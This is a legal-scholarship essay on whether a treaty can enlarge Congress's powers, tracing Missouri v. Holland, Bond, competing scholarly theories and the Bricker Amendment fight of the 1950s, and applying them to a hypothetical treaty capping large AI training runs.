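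The question matters more now than it did to the founders. Before the Second World War, Sloss counts only about fifteen to twenty published decisions in which American courts held that a treaty was not self-executing. Courts now do so routinely, and each such treaty needs a statute. Galbraith, in *Silences in the Bond Case*, finds Scalia inconsistent because he accepted the doctrine of non-self-execution, which grew out of practice and court decisions, but rejected the congressional power that developed alongside it.

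### The peace treaty that the states broke

Under the Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, Congress could make treaties but depended on the states to carry them out. Its negotiators tried to use this weakness to their advantage in the 1782 peace talks with Britain. Benjamin Franklin and John Jay told the British that Congress had no power over prewar debts. Then John Adams arrived and, before speaking to his colleagues, told the British that he had "no notion of cheating any Body". The Americans had to concede the debts. They also promised no further confiscations from Loyalists, the Americans who had sided with Britain, and no further prosecutions of them. On property already seized, Congress promised only to recommend that the states return it.

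The states broke these promises. New York denied the vote and public office to people who had sided with the British, and several states obstructed British creditors. Britain kept its troops in forts on American territory, and in 1786 its foreign secretary told Adams that Britain would cooperate when the United States showed it meant to keep its side of the treaty. Jay, by then in charge of foreign affairs, concluded that many of the British complaints were justified. Congress unanimously adopted his proposals in March 1787 but could only ask the states to repeal the offending laws.

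The country was also in a depression and wanted trade treaties, but Sloss writes that European governments held back because Congress could not guarantee that the states would comply. In 1785 the Duke of Dorset, Britain's ambassador in Paris, asked the American negotiators whether they had authority from the separate states. He worried that any one state could make an agreement "totally fruitless and ineffectual".

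The Constitutional Convention met in Philadelphia two months after Congress adopted Jay's proposals. Madison had listed treaty violations among the old system's vices, and Edmund Randolph of Virginia raised them near the start of the convention. *A Civilized Nation* (Golove and Hulsebosch, 2010) even argues that the main purpose of the Constitution was to win the new country acceptance among Europe's "civilized states".

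This history makes it very unlikely that the founders wanted to leave compliance with treaties to the states. It is less clear about which part of the Constitution gives Congress the power to secure that compliance. The founders' main remedy was the Supremacy Clause. Galbraith concedes that they said little about the Necessary and Proper Clause in connection with treaties, and explains that they expected treaties to be law without legislation from Congress.

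### What the founders said about treaties

The debates over the Constitution are better evidence about treaties than about statutes. In Philadelphia, George Mason of Virginia complained that the President and Senate could "sell the whole Country by means of Treaties". Golove shows that delegates responded to such fears by arguing over who should approve treaties, and did not propose to limit the subjects treaties could cover. At Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788, Mason, who opposed the Constitution, warned that a treaty could let foreigners buy land anywhere in the country, which was then a matter for state law. He said "We wish not to refuse, but to guard, this power", and asked for a stricter vote on treaties rather than a narrower power.

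Golove finds only one remark that arguably supports his opponents. George Nicholas, who favoured ratification, told the Virginia convention that a treaty could not be "inconsistent with the delegated powers". Golove argues that Nicholas was answering a fear about individual rights, and notes that Nicholas had just compared the American treaty power to that of the British king. This reading is plausible, but Madison told the same convention that the object of treaties was "the regulation of intercourse with foreign nations", which is hard to reconcile with a power to make treaties on any subject.

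In *The Treaty Power and American Federalism, Part II*, Bradley (2000) called Golove's history rich in detail but "methodologically inconsistent and tendentious". Even if one accepts all of that history, the speakers in it were discussing what a treaty could cover, not what Congress could enact afterwards.

### Congress fills the gap

That question came up soon after ratification. According to Meyer, members of Congress relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause for laws carrying out the Jay Treaty in 1796 and a commercial agreement with Britain in 1815. Galbraith also cites later laws on extradition and trademarks. The trademark laws closely parallel the bird laws. In 1879 the Supreme Court struck down a national trademark statute because it exceeded Congress's powers, but expressly left open whether Congress could protect trademarks to carry out a treaty.

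In *Neely v. Henkel* (1901) the Court stated the rule that Holmes later used. Charles Neely had handled money for the postal service in Cuba during the American army's occupation. After officials accused him of embezzlement and police arrested him in New York, Congress passed a law allowing the government to send him back for trial. Neely argued that the law was unconstitutional. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress may pass appropriate laws to "give efficacy to any stipulations" that the President and Senate may put in a treaty. He connected the law to the peace treaty with Spain, in which the United States had accepted a duty to protect life and property in Cuba.

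Holmes therefore did not invent his sentence about the statute, although he did not cite *Neely* for it. But *Neely* was an easy case, because no state claimed the right to decide whether Neely went back to Cuba, and Congress might have relied on its military powers over occupied territory. Harlan gave hardly more reasoning than Holmes did. Golove and Lederman say that both justices could be brief because nobody disputed the point, and that no one took the contrary argument seriously for more than 215 years. This slightly overstates the case, because although Rosenkranz's reading of the text was new in 2005, Missouri's lawyers had proposed the same result in 1920.

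### Why the states cannot do it instead

Defenders also repeat the government's argument from 1920 that if federal negotiators could not make agreements on a subject, no one in the country could. California could not promise Japan that it would stop large training runs, and if the treaty power did not cover the subject, the federal government could not either.

Golove argues that people who find this acceptable confuse the purpose of a treaty with the concession made to achieve it. In the 1790s, for example, the United States wanted its citizens to be able to own land abroad, and in return it had to let foreigners own land in the American states. Protecting Americans abroad is a federal matter, and only the concession affects state law. The other government helps decide what that concession is. If one state refuses to make it, the foreign government may retaliate against the whole country.

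One possible answer is that the Constitution lets states make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents. Golove replies that lawyers have always read this provision narrowly. As late as 1922, one scholar reported that no state had ever tried to use it with a foreign country. The few later examples include a bridge over the Niagara River, a highway between Minnesota and Manitoba, and cooperation against forest fires.

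A harder objection is that the argument shows the federal government needs a broad power to make treaties, but Scalia's view of the statute doesn't limit that power. The President could still sign the treaty and ask the states to pass the laws. Sloss describes how this worked with an uncontroversial convention on collecting child support across borders, a subject that state courts already handled. The United States signed it in 2007 and the Senate consented in 2010, but by December 2014 only twelve states had adopted the necessary amendments. Congress had by then made some federal benefits depend on adoption.

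State legislation is therefore possible, but it is slow, and any one state can delay the rest. That would be tolerable for some treaties, but a ban on large training runs would achieve little if forty-nine states adopted it and the data centres moved to the fiftieth.

### The two-thirds vote as protection for the states

Defenders of *Missouri v. Holland* argue that the Senate gives the states the protection they need from treaties. In 1786 John Jay asked Congress for permission to give up navigation of the Mississippi for twenty-five years in return for trade with Spain. Seven states, led by the North, agreed, although treaties needed the approval of nine. The southern states were furious, because their westward expansion depended on the river. Hugh Williamson, a delegate to the Philadelphia convention, later recalled that after this episode the delegates would not trust the Mississippi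 to a "meer Majority". They gave a minority of senators the power to block any treaty.

Golove sees the Senate's judgment as a substitute for legal limits on the subjects of treaties. Senators were to decide case by case whether a treaty's benefit to the nation justified what it took from the states.

State legislatures chose senators until the Seventeenth Amendment gave that choice to voters in 1913, and critics say the states then lost the protection it gave them. Sloss answers that the two-thirds vote required for a treaty is still a substantial barrier. Golove and Lederman point out that the 34 senators who can block a treaty may represent a tiny part of the population.

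This answers only half of the objection, because a senator who depends on voters may be glad to see the state legislature overruled. The two-thirds rule therefore no longer protects state governments as such. It still protects regions whose people oppose a treaty, and the quarrel over the Mississippi suggests that this was always its main use. Opponents of the Constitution complained in 1788 that if few senators attended, ten of them could approve a treaty. Today 34 could do so if only the minimum number attended, though such low attendance is hard to imagine for an important treaty.

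A more serious weakness is that the two-thirds requirement applies to the treaty and not to the statute. Ordinary majorities can pass the statute, perhaps many years later, and make it as broad as the treaty's wording allows. The senators who approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 were probably not thinking about prosecuting someone for putting chemicals on a doorknob in Pennsylvania. Congressional-executive agreements don't require a two-thirds vote at all, so this part of the defence does not extend to them.

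### Whether this amends the Constitution by treaty

A constitutional amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Critics object that if a treaty can give Congress a power it lacked, the President and two thirds of the senators present can in effect amend the Constitution by themselves.

Defenders reply that a new treaty does not change the Constitution. The Necessary and Proper Clause always covered the treaty power, and a new treaty gives Congress a new occasion to use the clause. Other federal powers also grow with events. Golove gives the example of Congress's power to punish "Offences against the Law of Nations", which expands when international law recognizes a new offence. Similarly, Congress could not govern Alaska until the United States bought it by treaty in 1867, and nobody thinks the purchase amended the Constitution. A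 treaty still cannot override the Bill of Rights or abolish a state's republican government.

The remaining danger is a sham treaty. Henkin imagined a President who wanted a uniform American divorce law and persuaded Canada's prime minister to put it in a treaty. He called this a "mock-marriage" and thought it would not count as a treaty. Golove would go further and reject it even if Canada adopted the same law, unless the two countries had some real interest in each other's divorces. He also doubts that a treaty could set rules for municipal parking.

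Bradley replied that Golove's limit lacks "any meaningful content", and it is weak as a limit for courts to enforce. Golove himself notes that in more than two hundred years the Supreme Court has never struck down a treaty for going beyond the treaty power, and he sees no reason to regret it. The defenders also disagree about Thomas's view that treaties may not regulate purely domestic affairs. Sloss accepts it but doubts that judges should ever strike down a treaty on that ground. Golove and Lederman think it would rule out human rights treaties, which deal with how governments treat their own people.

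"Amendment" is the wrong word, but the critics are right that this view relies mostly on senators to restrain the treaty power. A treaty to stop the largest training runs would easily pass even Golove's test, because other governments would want that promise from the United States. A treaty on whether American schools may use chatbots to mark homework would be much harder to defend.

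## The case that it does not

Critics of *Missouri v. Holland* want courts to enforce limits rather than leave this judgment to senators, but they disagree about which limits. Some would give Congress no extra power when the country joins a treaty. Others would restrict the treaties themselves, either by subject or by applying the limits that already bind Congress. A more moderate group would let Congress carry out a treaty but have judges check that the statute goes no further than the treaty requires. A statute that fails under one of these positions can survive under another.

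### A power "to make Treaties"

In *Executing the Treaty Power*, Rosenkranz (2005) begins by grammatically joining the Necessary and Proper Clause to the clause that gives the President power "to make Treaties", which he thinks no scholar had properly done before. The combined sentence lets Congress pass laws that are necessary and proper for carrying into execution the power to make treaties.

On this reading, Congress could pay for John Jay's passage to Britain to negotiate the Jay Treaty, for research into whether a treaty was wise, or for spies to help the negotiators. But once the President has ratified a treaty, it has already been made, and Congress has to rely on one of its other powers, such as the commerce power, to carry it out.

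Rosenkranz finds the same distinction in William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist. Blackstone wrote that the king could make treaties, but a treaty changed English law only when Parliament passed an act. Rosenkranz also cites a 1989 Supreme Court decision, which held that a civil rights statute protecting the right "to make" contracts did not cover how one party treated the other after the contract was made. Congress extended the statute to performance two years later, but that does not show that the Court misread the old words. Scalia relied on the same decision in *Bond*, since a treaty is a kind of contract between nations.

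The grammar is less decisive than Rosenkranz suggests. Law & Liberty's *The Treaty Power and the Necessary and Proper Clause* argues that the grammar shows at most an ambiguity, because enforcing a treaty can also be described as carrying out the power to make it. Justice Joseph Story wrote in 1842 that the Constitution "nowhere in positive terms" gives Congress the power to carry treaties into effect. But he also noted that Congress had constantly passed laws to do so, and that people traced the power to the government's duty to keep its promises.

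Rosenkranz also argues that a treaty is the product of a power, not a power itself. He compares treaties with statutes. Congress has the power to make laws, but nobody thinks each new law lets Congress pass whatever else would help that law succeed. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because the commerce power did not cover it. The government's lawyers could have argued that the ban protected Congress's existing spending on education, since frightened children learn less. They did not, and Rosenkranz thinks the argument would have let Congress enlarge its own powers one statute at a time.

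Rosenkranz's comparison with the spending power helps his opponents more than he acknowledges. In 2004 the Court upheld a federal law against bribing officials of bodies that receive at least $10,000 in federal money. Rosenkranz argues that this law carries out Congress's power to spend, not any particular spending statute. But the law protects money that Congress has already decided to spend. If that counts as carrying out the spending power, then keeping a promise already made in a treaty can count as carrying out the treaty power.

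Court judgments raise the same problem. Courts issue judgments by exercising the judicial power, and Congress has had federal marshals enforce them since 1789. On Rosenkranz's logic, Congress could help judges reach their decisions but could not send anyone to enforce them. He could answer that the Constitution grants "the judicial Power" as a whole, whereas it grants a power "to make" treaties. That difference is real, but one verb is weak support for such a large limit on Congress. Examples like these support Golove and Lederman's warning that his reading threatens much of the federal code.

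Rosenkranz has a stronger reply to Sloss's argument that keeping one treaty makes the next easier to negotiate. If France refused to negotiate with the United States until Congress banned guns near schools, the ban would plainly help the President make treaties. It would also help the President appoint someone who refused to serve until Congress passed it. Yet hardly anyone would say that a foreign government or a nominee can give Congress a new power by demanding that Congress use it. But a defender of *Missouri v. Holland* does not need Sloss's argument, because it is enough to say that keeping a treaty is part of carrying out the power that produced it.

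Rosenkranz adds that a statute may never be strictly "necessary" to carry out a treaty, because the President and Senate could have made the treaty self-executing. This argument fails for any treaty that calls for prison sentences or federal spending, since courts doubt that a treaty alone can authorize either.

He also cites Hamilton and Madison, who both believed that the Necessary and Proper Clause added nothing to the Constitution. Without the clause, he argues, Congress would have no claim to carry out treaties, because the treaty power belongs to the President. Madison's own words give this argument little support. Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 44 that without the clause, the means of executing the general powers "would have resulted to the government by unavoidable implication", and he did not limit the remark to the powers of Congress.

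Rosenkranz is right that scholars had neglected the question. Golove's 240 pages give it two paragraphs.

### Guns near schools and a treaty with Latvia

In his *Bond* opinion, which Thomas joined, Scalia adopted this reading of the text and then described what the government could do under Holmes's rule. He imagined the United States and Latvia agreeing that "neither sovereign would permit the carrying of guns near schools". Under *Missouri v. Holland*, Congress could then pass the law that the Court had struck down in *Lopez*. He also imagined an Antipolygamy Convention that led Congress to rewrite part of a state's inheritance law, which Hamilton had used as an example of something Congress obviously could not do. Scalia concluded that Holmes had left Congress "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power", the broad authority to legislate for the public good that states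 have and Congress lacks.

Eric Posner, a law professor, replied that the United States and Latvia have not made such a treaty, and suggested that countries do not make treaties about each other's internal affairs because they have no reason to. That is a fair answer about Latvia, but Congress might not need a new treaty, and old treaties with sweeping language are a greater danger than a plot with a foreign government. Rosenkranz collects scholars' proposals that Congress use the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a broad human rights treaty that the United States joined in 1992, to re-enact laws on religious freedom and violence against women that the Court had struck down in whole or in part. One of the scholars, Gerald Neuman, later accepted that a court might well reject the religious freedom law as a subterfuge.

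Scalia explained that the problem has grown since Holmes's time, when most treaties were between two countries and covered a few subjects, such as military alliances, neutrality and trade. Governments have since made many treaties at large international conferences, and these often regulate how a country treats its own citizens.

Rosenkranz also objects that Holmes's rule evades Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution. In a 2014 article on *Bond*, he wrote that the President and the Senate could get around the list of Congress's powers with the help of, "say, Zimbabwe". The rule's defenders reply that a treaty only gives Congress a new occasion to use an old clause. This is logically sound, but it leaves the practical worry that the list will stop limiting Congress if such occasions are easy to create.

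They are much easier to create if the rule extends beyond treaties. Rosenkranz points out that the American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law applied the rule even to sole executive agreements. A President could then enlarge the powers of Congress without any senator's vote. In *Missouri v. Holland's Second Holding* (2008), Vázquez defends the basic holding but calls this extension weak. He is right, because the extension gives up the two-thirds Senate vote, which is the best safeguard that defenders of the holding can offer.

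Scalia also asked why a treaty should be able to override the Tenth Amendment when everyone agrees that it cannot override freedom of speech. He argued that dividing power between the federal government and the states also protects liberty. But unlike the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to do certain things, the Tenth reserves to the states whatever powers the Constitution has not given to the federal government, so it does not determine how far the treaty power extends.

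Scalia had a better answer to the objection that Congress should be able to do by statute whatever a self-executing treaty could do. Suppose the federal government wanted to control who inherits when someone dies without a will. To do this with a self-executing treaty, the President and two thirds of the senators present would have to agree on every detail of an inheritance code. With a treaty that needed legislation, they would have to agree only that they wanted power over the subject, and Congress could then write the code and rewrite it whenever it liked.

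Scalia said that ordinary legislation could not change a self-executing treaty. That is doubtful, because when a statute conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute, though perhaps not on a subject outside Congress's powers. The main point still holds for vague treaties. It is much weaker when the treaty itself sets a precise rule, because the senators who approve it know what they are approving. The bird treaty, for example, set a closed season.

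### Treaties on purely domestic subjects

Scalia's argument about the statute does not apply to self-executing treaties. Thomas thought these posed an even greater threat, because the House has no vote on them. He therefore argued in *Bond* that the treaty power itself is limited, so that treaties may arrange "intercourse with other nations", meaning dealings with them, but may not regulate purely domestic affairs.

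Galbraith complains that Scalia's opinion ignores constitutional history from the framing onward, but Thomas's opinion is almost entirely about history. He begins with the early writers on international law, who described treaties about war, peace, alliances, trade and the return of captives. He then turns to treaties the United States made before the Constitution. When these affected legal rights inside the country, they dealt only with foreigners or foreign property. An agreement with the Netherlands, for example, gave Dutch subjects who died in America a right to burial.

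Justice Thomas's best evidence comes from the 1796 debate over the Jay Treaty. Representative James Hillhouse of Connecticut supported the treaty power but told the House that it could not reach laws concerning only the country's own citizens, in which "no foreign nation" had any interest. He said a treaty on such a matter would be void, like a contract between two people to control a third. Jefferson wrote much the same in his manual for the Senate. These statements are more useful than most founding-era evidence because both men were describing the limits of the treaty power in general.

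Thomas thought the Court could adopt his limit without overruling what Holmes had said about the bird treaty, because birds that crossed a border were naturally a subject for two countries to discuss. The government's lawyer in *Missouri v. Holland* had argued the case on that basis, and had left open whether a treaty could protect game that never leaves the United States. In *Bond*, the government's lawyer conceded that "there may well be a line to be drawn" around the proper subjects of treaties. Thomas pointed out that Golove himself had written that nearly every authority recognized some such limit. In *An Intersubjective Treaty Power*, Hollis also concludes that there is such a limit, whether or not the rules of federalism also apply to treaties.

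There is good evidence for a limit, but it is much harder to say where it lies. Thomas admitted that the line might not always be obvious, but said this was no reason to ignore it. Alito joined him but used a different phrase, "matters of legitimate international concern". Rosenkranz observes that the two tests could give different results. In the case of human rights, for example, many governments are concerned about how other countries treat their own citizens, even when no foreigner is involved and the countries have no dealings with each other over it.

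The legal scholar Michael Ramsey prefers a looser test, under which a treaty need only cover something of genuine concern to the countries that sign it. Law & Liberty's *Federalism and the Treaty Power* defends Thomas's stricter test against Ramsey's. *The Boundless Treaty Power Within a Bounded Constitution* (2015) rejects any limit on what subjects a treaty can cover and would keep only the constraints that apply to every federal power. Vázquez accepts that a limit exists but thinks very few treaties made in good faith would exceed it today, and he has difficulty imagining a court striking one down.

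A treaty with Prussia from the 1780s shows why a list of subjects will not settle the matter. It protected Prussians' freedom of worship in America and their right to an undisturbed grave. Burial seems a local matter, and Congress has no listed power over graveyards. Vázquez explains that it became an international matter because Prussia promised to treat Americans the same way. The example is consistent with Thomas's view, since the treaty protected foreigners. But if a matching promise from abroad is enough, a promise from Latvia about guns could make guns an international matter too.

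Alito's opinion illustrates the difficulty. He thought controlling real chemical weapons was a matter of great international concern, so the core of the Chemical Weapons Convention was valid. But if the convention required the United States to punish conduct like Bond's, he wrote, it exceeded the treaty power to that extent. Rosenkranz, who agreed with the result, was struck by how quickly Alito reached it. The Court had not held a treaty unconstitutional in 225 years, and Bond had not argued that this one was.

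### Giving treaties the same limits as Congress

Golove's opponent Curtis Bradley argued in *The Treaty Power and American Federalism* (1998) that the line between domestic and international matters is too hard to define and that courts would be unlikely to use it to restrict treaties much. He proposed instead to protect federalism by subjecting treaties to "the same federalism restrictions that apply to Congress's legislative powers".

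Vázquez explains that under this view, the President and Senate could still make a promise on any subject. But if the subject lay outside Congress's powers, the promise could not become federal law, either by itself or through a statute, and the states would have to carry it out. Rosenkranz, by contrast, accepts that a self-executing treaty can go beyond Congress's powers.

Bradley's rule is the simpler of the two, because under it federal power does not depend on whether the negotiators wrote a prohibition or a promise to prohibit. It also gives courts limits they already know how to apply.

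The Constitution, however, grants the treaty power and Congress's legislative powers separately and for different purposes. Vázquez writes that confining treaties to subjects on which Congress can legislate would be like confining the power over the army and navy to the power to establish post offices. The Prussian treaty is also strong evidence against Bradley's view. The founders declared existing treaties to be supreme law, including this one, although its promises about worship and burial fell under none of Congress's listed powers.

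Vázquez also thinks that Bradley's and Rosenkranz's positions would bring back the weakness the founders set out to fix. The founders wanted treaties to be few and reliable. Gouverneur Morris told the Philadelphia convention that "the more difficulty in making treaties, the more value will be set on them". People with this attitude are unlikely to have let the President make binding promises that the states were free to break. Thomas's limit avoids this objection because it would stop the United States from making such promises.

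### Enforcing only what the treaty requires

Ramsey (2015), in *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties*, rejects Scalia's reading of the Constitution but takes his fear seriously. He argues that making and enforcing treaties are too closely connected for the Necessary and Proper Clause to cover only one of them. But if Congress alone decides what a treaty means and what enforcing it requires, ordinary majorities can claim powers that the two thirds of senators who approved the treaty never meant to create. Ramsey would therefore have courts review both decisions.

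A court would first interpret the treaty itself rather than simply accept Congress's reading, and would presume that the treaty did not affect purely domestic matters. It would then ask whether the statute was a necessary and proper way of enforcing the treaty, including whether the states could enforce it instead. Ramsey thinks Bond's prosecution fails both tests, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover what she did and, even if it had, Pennsylvania's laws were enough to meet the United States' obligation.

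Existing law gives Congress more latitude than Ramsey's approach would. Rosenkranz's 2014 article cites decisions suggesting that a statute need only have a rational connection to the treaty. In one, from 1957, a federal trial court in California thought a drug law that covered marijuana was valid, even though the treaties it carried out did not mention the drug. The court reasoned that marijuana was related to the problem of drug addiction. Under Ramsey's approach, a court would face a harder question, since a treaty that bans one drug does not obviously require a country to ban another.

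Vázquez distinguishes obligations from aspirations to address the vaguest treaties. Under a literal reading of *Missouri v. Holland*, these treaties give Congress the most power, because almost any law can advance a vague aim. They also pass the Senate most easily, since they seem to require so little. Vázquez would leave aspirations to the states, because a country cannot violate an aspiration.

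Rosenkranz sees a hint of the same idea in Alito's opinion. Alito considered what the convention might "obligate" the United States to enact, and did not join Scalia's claim that treaties never add to Congress's power. He may therefore believe that Congress can go beyond its enumerated powers only when a valid treaty requires it to. Rosenkranz notes that this would be a new rule, and a single paragraph by one justice is weak support for it.

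These tests have their own difficulties. Rosenkranz imagines a treaty in which the United States promises to regulate family law "in a manner that best protects the institution of the family". This promise is worded as an obligation, but it would justify almost any family law Congress wanted to pass. A judge using Vázquez's test would have to treat promises that are too vague as aspirations, and would need a way to decide which ones those are. Felizardo points out in *The Modern Treaty-Executing Power* that some treaties set up international organizations that adopt new rules later, so what a treaty requires can change after the Senate has voted.

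Ramsey's question about the states is also harder to answer in cases unlike *Bond*, which involved assault, a crime in every state. If a treaty deals with something the states have never regulated, a judge would have to guess whether all fifty would act and how long other governments would wait.

Even so, this approach fits the evidence better than the others. The founders were determined that the country should keep its treaties, and this approach is consistent with that. It also makes the statute that follows a treaty depend partly on what two-thirds of the Senate approved. Judges would compare a statute with a treaty, which is closer to their ordinary work than deciding which subjects are international.

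### A cap on training runs and a hobbyist far below it

Suppose the United States joins a treaty in which each country "undertakes to prohibit" training runs above 10^27 operations. Congress then makes it a crime to train an AI model of any size without a federal licence, and the law expressly covers training inside a single state. The sponsors explain that small experiments can teach people how to build dangerous models with less computing power.

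A hobbyist in Oregon spends three weeks training a small language model on her gaming computer without a licence. She uses about 10^20 operations, one ten-millionth of the cap. A company in California, also without a licence, starts a training run above the cap. Prosecutors charge both and, as in *Bond*, rely on the treaty alone.

| Approach | Can Congress punish the company? | Can Congress punish the hobbyist? |
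|---|---|---|
| Holmes's rule, with a rational connection to the treaty | Yes | Probably |
| Rosenkranz and Scalia | No | No |
| Bradley | No | No |
| Alito, using Thomas's limit on subjects | Probably | Probably not |
| Ramsey | Yes | No |

The first row shows why the critics are worried. The treaty has nothing to do with gaming computers, but the sponsors' explanation connects small experiments to large dangers at least as well as the California court connected marijuana to the drugs named in the treaties.

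Under Rosenkranz's reading, Congress could not use the treaty to regulate the hobbyist, but it also could not use it to regulate the company, whose conduct was the reason for the treaty. The United States would have made a valid promise that Congress could keep only by relying on another power. The negotiators could try writing the ban as a self-executing treaty. Rosenkranz would accept that as federal law, though probably without prison sentences to enforce it. Bradley would not accept it if the subject lay outside Congress's powers.

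Under Thomas's limit, a court would have to decide whether the cap concerns dealings between nations, since the company may be training its model with American staff and chips. One of the old treatises Thomas cites lists promises "not to fortify certain places" among the proper subjects of treaties. A country that makes such a promise restricts what happens on its own soil because a neighbour is afraid of it. Although a data centre belongs to a company rather than a government, other governments could have just as strong an interest in it as in a fortress. The cap should therefore pass under Thomas's wording, and more easily under Alito's.

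Thomas's limit alone does little for the hobbyist, because the treaty does not mention her and so her case cannot make it invalid. She would also need to argue, as Alito seems to, that the treaty gives Congress no power to punish conduct it does not require Congress to punish. If the treaty banned all unlicensed training, however small, Alito could say that this part exceeded the treaty power, as he said a requirement to criminalize conduct like Bond's would.

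Ramsey's approach separates the two defendants most clearly. The treaty requires the United States to stop the company but not the hobbyist, and a court could doubt that fifty separate state laws would reliably stop the company.

The harder cases lie between them. A company might divide one enormous run into eleven smaller ones, each just below the cap, and combine the results. A statute that counted linked runs together would only be enforcing the treaty. Congress could probably also require reports from anyone who used a tenth of the permitted amount, since inspectors cannot catch runs just over the cap if they never check runs below it. But inspectors do not need to watch a gaming computer in Oregon to enforce a cap ten million times higher. If the sponsors are worried about small experiments, Ramsey's approach would require them to seek a lower cap through negotiation and then win a two-thirds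 vote for it in the Senate.

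## The Bricker Amendment and the restraint that followed it

Modern critics of *Missouri v. Holland* hope that judges will limit the decision, but its opponents in the 1950s tried to reverse it by amending the Constitution. Senator John Bricker, a conservative Republican from Ohio, introduced his first proposal in 1951 and revised it repeatedly, so "the Bricker Amendment" refers to several texts. The version he introduced in January 1953 soon had 63 co-sponsors, who with Bricker made up 64 of the 96 senators, exactly the two thirds needed to pass it in the Senate. A year later the Senate came within one vote of passing a different text, which would have left *Missouri v. Holland* intact.

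### What alarmed the amendment's supporters

The campaign started among lawyers. *The Movement for the Bricker Amendment* (Dielman, 1980) traces it to Frank Holman, a Seattle lawyer who became president of the American Bar Association in the late 1940s. Holman disliked the United Nations' work on human rights. Secretary of State George Marshall told him that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding, but the UN planned to follow it with treaties that would be. One draft covered jobs, fair wages, housing and education. If the United States joined such a treaty, *Missouri v. Holland* would let Congress legislate on all of these subjects.

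Some of Holman's allies thought Congress already had this power. The United States had ratified the UN Charter as a treaty in 1945. In Articles 55 and 56, the members pledge to promote human rights, full employment and higher standards of living. Eberhard Deutsch, who sat on the bar association's committee on the United Nations, argued that under Holmes's rule the Charter had given Congress unlimited power to carry out treaties on every subject the Charter covered. Rosenkranz's later worry about broad human rights treaties is a version of the same argument.

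Alfred Schweppe, the committee's chairman, answered the argument that Congress could always undo a treaty's domestic effects by statute. He pointed out that the President could veto the statute, and Congress would then need two thirds of both houses to remove a rule that had needed only two thirds of the senators present. His point is sound for any treaty the sitting President wants to keep.

A California case seemed to confirm the danger. Sei Fujii, a Japanese immigrant, had bought land in Los Angeles County, but a state law barred him from owning it because Japanese immigrants could not become citizens. In 1950 a state appeals court ruled for him, holding that the UN Charter was supreme law and overrode the land law. Courts had upheld that law before, and Congress had passed no statute to carry out the Charter's human rights promises.

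In 1952 the California Supreme Court rejected this reasoning and held that those parts of the Charter were not self-executing. It struck down the land law anyway, under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Courts in Michigan and Iowa also declined to treat the Charter as enforceable law. By the time the Senate voted on the amendment, there was little sign that judges would use the Charter against state laws on their own. But these rulings did not refute Deutsch's argument, because treaties that are not self-executing are the ones Congress passes statutes to carry out.

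Holman's warnings about the Genocide Convention were much weaker. The convention, which President Truman sent to the Senate in 1949, covers "serious bodily or mental harm" to members of a racial or ethnic group. Holman imagined a white driver who accidentally killed a Black child and had to stand trial in The Hague for genocide. But the convention applies only to people who intend to destroy a group. Duane Tananbaum, the amendment's leading historian, concluded that most of the bar association's objections to the convention had no basis in reality. Bricker had a better example in the UN's draft statute for an international criminal court, which would have allowed the court to try Americans abroad without a jury and convict them by majority vote.

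Supporters also resented agreements that Presidents made without the Senate. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt settled claims with the Soviet Union through an exchange of letters, and in *Belmont* and *Pink* the Supreme Court let the settlement override state law. Bricker said that limiting treaties without limiting these agreements would be "like locking the front door, but leaving the back door open".

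The supporters' most useful quotation came from John Foster Dulles, a prominent international lawyer. In April 1952 he told a bar association meeting in Louisville that "treaty-law can override the Constitution". He said treaties could take powers from the states and cut across the Bill of Rights. Nine months later he became President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, and soon had to argue against the amendment his speech had helped promote.

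Dulles had claimed that treaties could override both the powers of the states and the Bill of Rights. *Missouri v. Holland* supported the first claim, but no Supreme Court decision had supported the second, and the Court rejected it in *Reid v. Covert* in 1957. Yet the campaign gained much of its popular appeal from the claim about the Bill of Rights, because people who did not care which level of government regulated migratory birds could still fear losing the right to a jury.

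### Segregation and the treaty power

Many supporters also wanted to keep Congress from interfering with racial segregation. Southern states still separated Black and white children by law. Conservative lawyers thought that Congress had little power to intervene, partly because the Supreme Court had struck down a federal ban on discrimination by private businesses in 1883. A human rights treaty might supply that power, as the treaty in Missouri v. Holland had done for the protection of migratory birds.

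Supporters of federal civil rights laws also raised this possibility. In 1947 President Truman's Committee on Civil Rights listed the treaty power among the possible foundations for such laws, citing *Missouri v. Holland*. In 1951 an organization called the Civil Rights Congress petitioned the United Nations, accusing the United States of genocide against Black Americans.

Holman shared the concern about race. According to the scholar Youngnok Koo, whom Dielman quotes, Holman feared that a covenant promising racial equality would change "the existing social patterns on the American domestic scene". The constitutional argument does not depend on this motive, since a person could want Congress to abolish segregation and still doubt that a treaty could give it the power. But in the early 1950s, as many of the amendment's supporters knew, protecting the states from treaties would have helped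 to protect segregation.

Even so, southern senators were divided on the amendment. The Congressional Record (1954) lists each senator's vote on Bricker's text on February 25, 1954. Of the 22 senators from the eleven former Confederate states, ten voted for it and twelve against.

J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, one of the twelve, also appealed to states' rights. He thought small states were safest if treaties continued to need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. He compared this requirement with the two-thirds rule for ending debate, which let a minority of senators block a bill. Southern senators had been using that rule against civil rights bills, so Fulbright's opposition to the amendment does not show that he wanted Congress to end segregation.

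### What each clause would have done

In June 1953 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a text that drew on proposals by Bricker, Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah and the bar association. Its first clause provided that any part of a treaty that conflicted with the Constitution would have no force or effect. Eisenhower mocked this as adding to the Constitution a rule against violating it. The clause would not have reversed *Missouri v. Holland*, because Holmes had found no conflict between the bird treaty and the Constitution.

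The second clause, known as the "which clause", was aimed at Holmes's rule. It provided that a treaty would become law inside the country "only through legislation which would be valid in the absence of treaty".

The words "only through legislation" would have ended self-execution, giving the House a say whenever a treaty was to change American law. The rest of the clause would have limited that legislation by requiring courts to ask whether Congress could have passed it without the treaty. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act would have failed this test in 1918 if the trial judges in Arkansas and Kansas were right about Congress's powers.

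Bricker's own draft of January 1953 lacked this test and required only "appropriate legislation", which would have left Congress free to rely on Holmes's rule. Dielman traces the stricter wording to Watkins's proposal, which the bar association had largely drafted.

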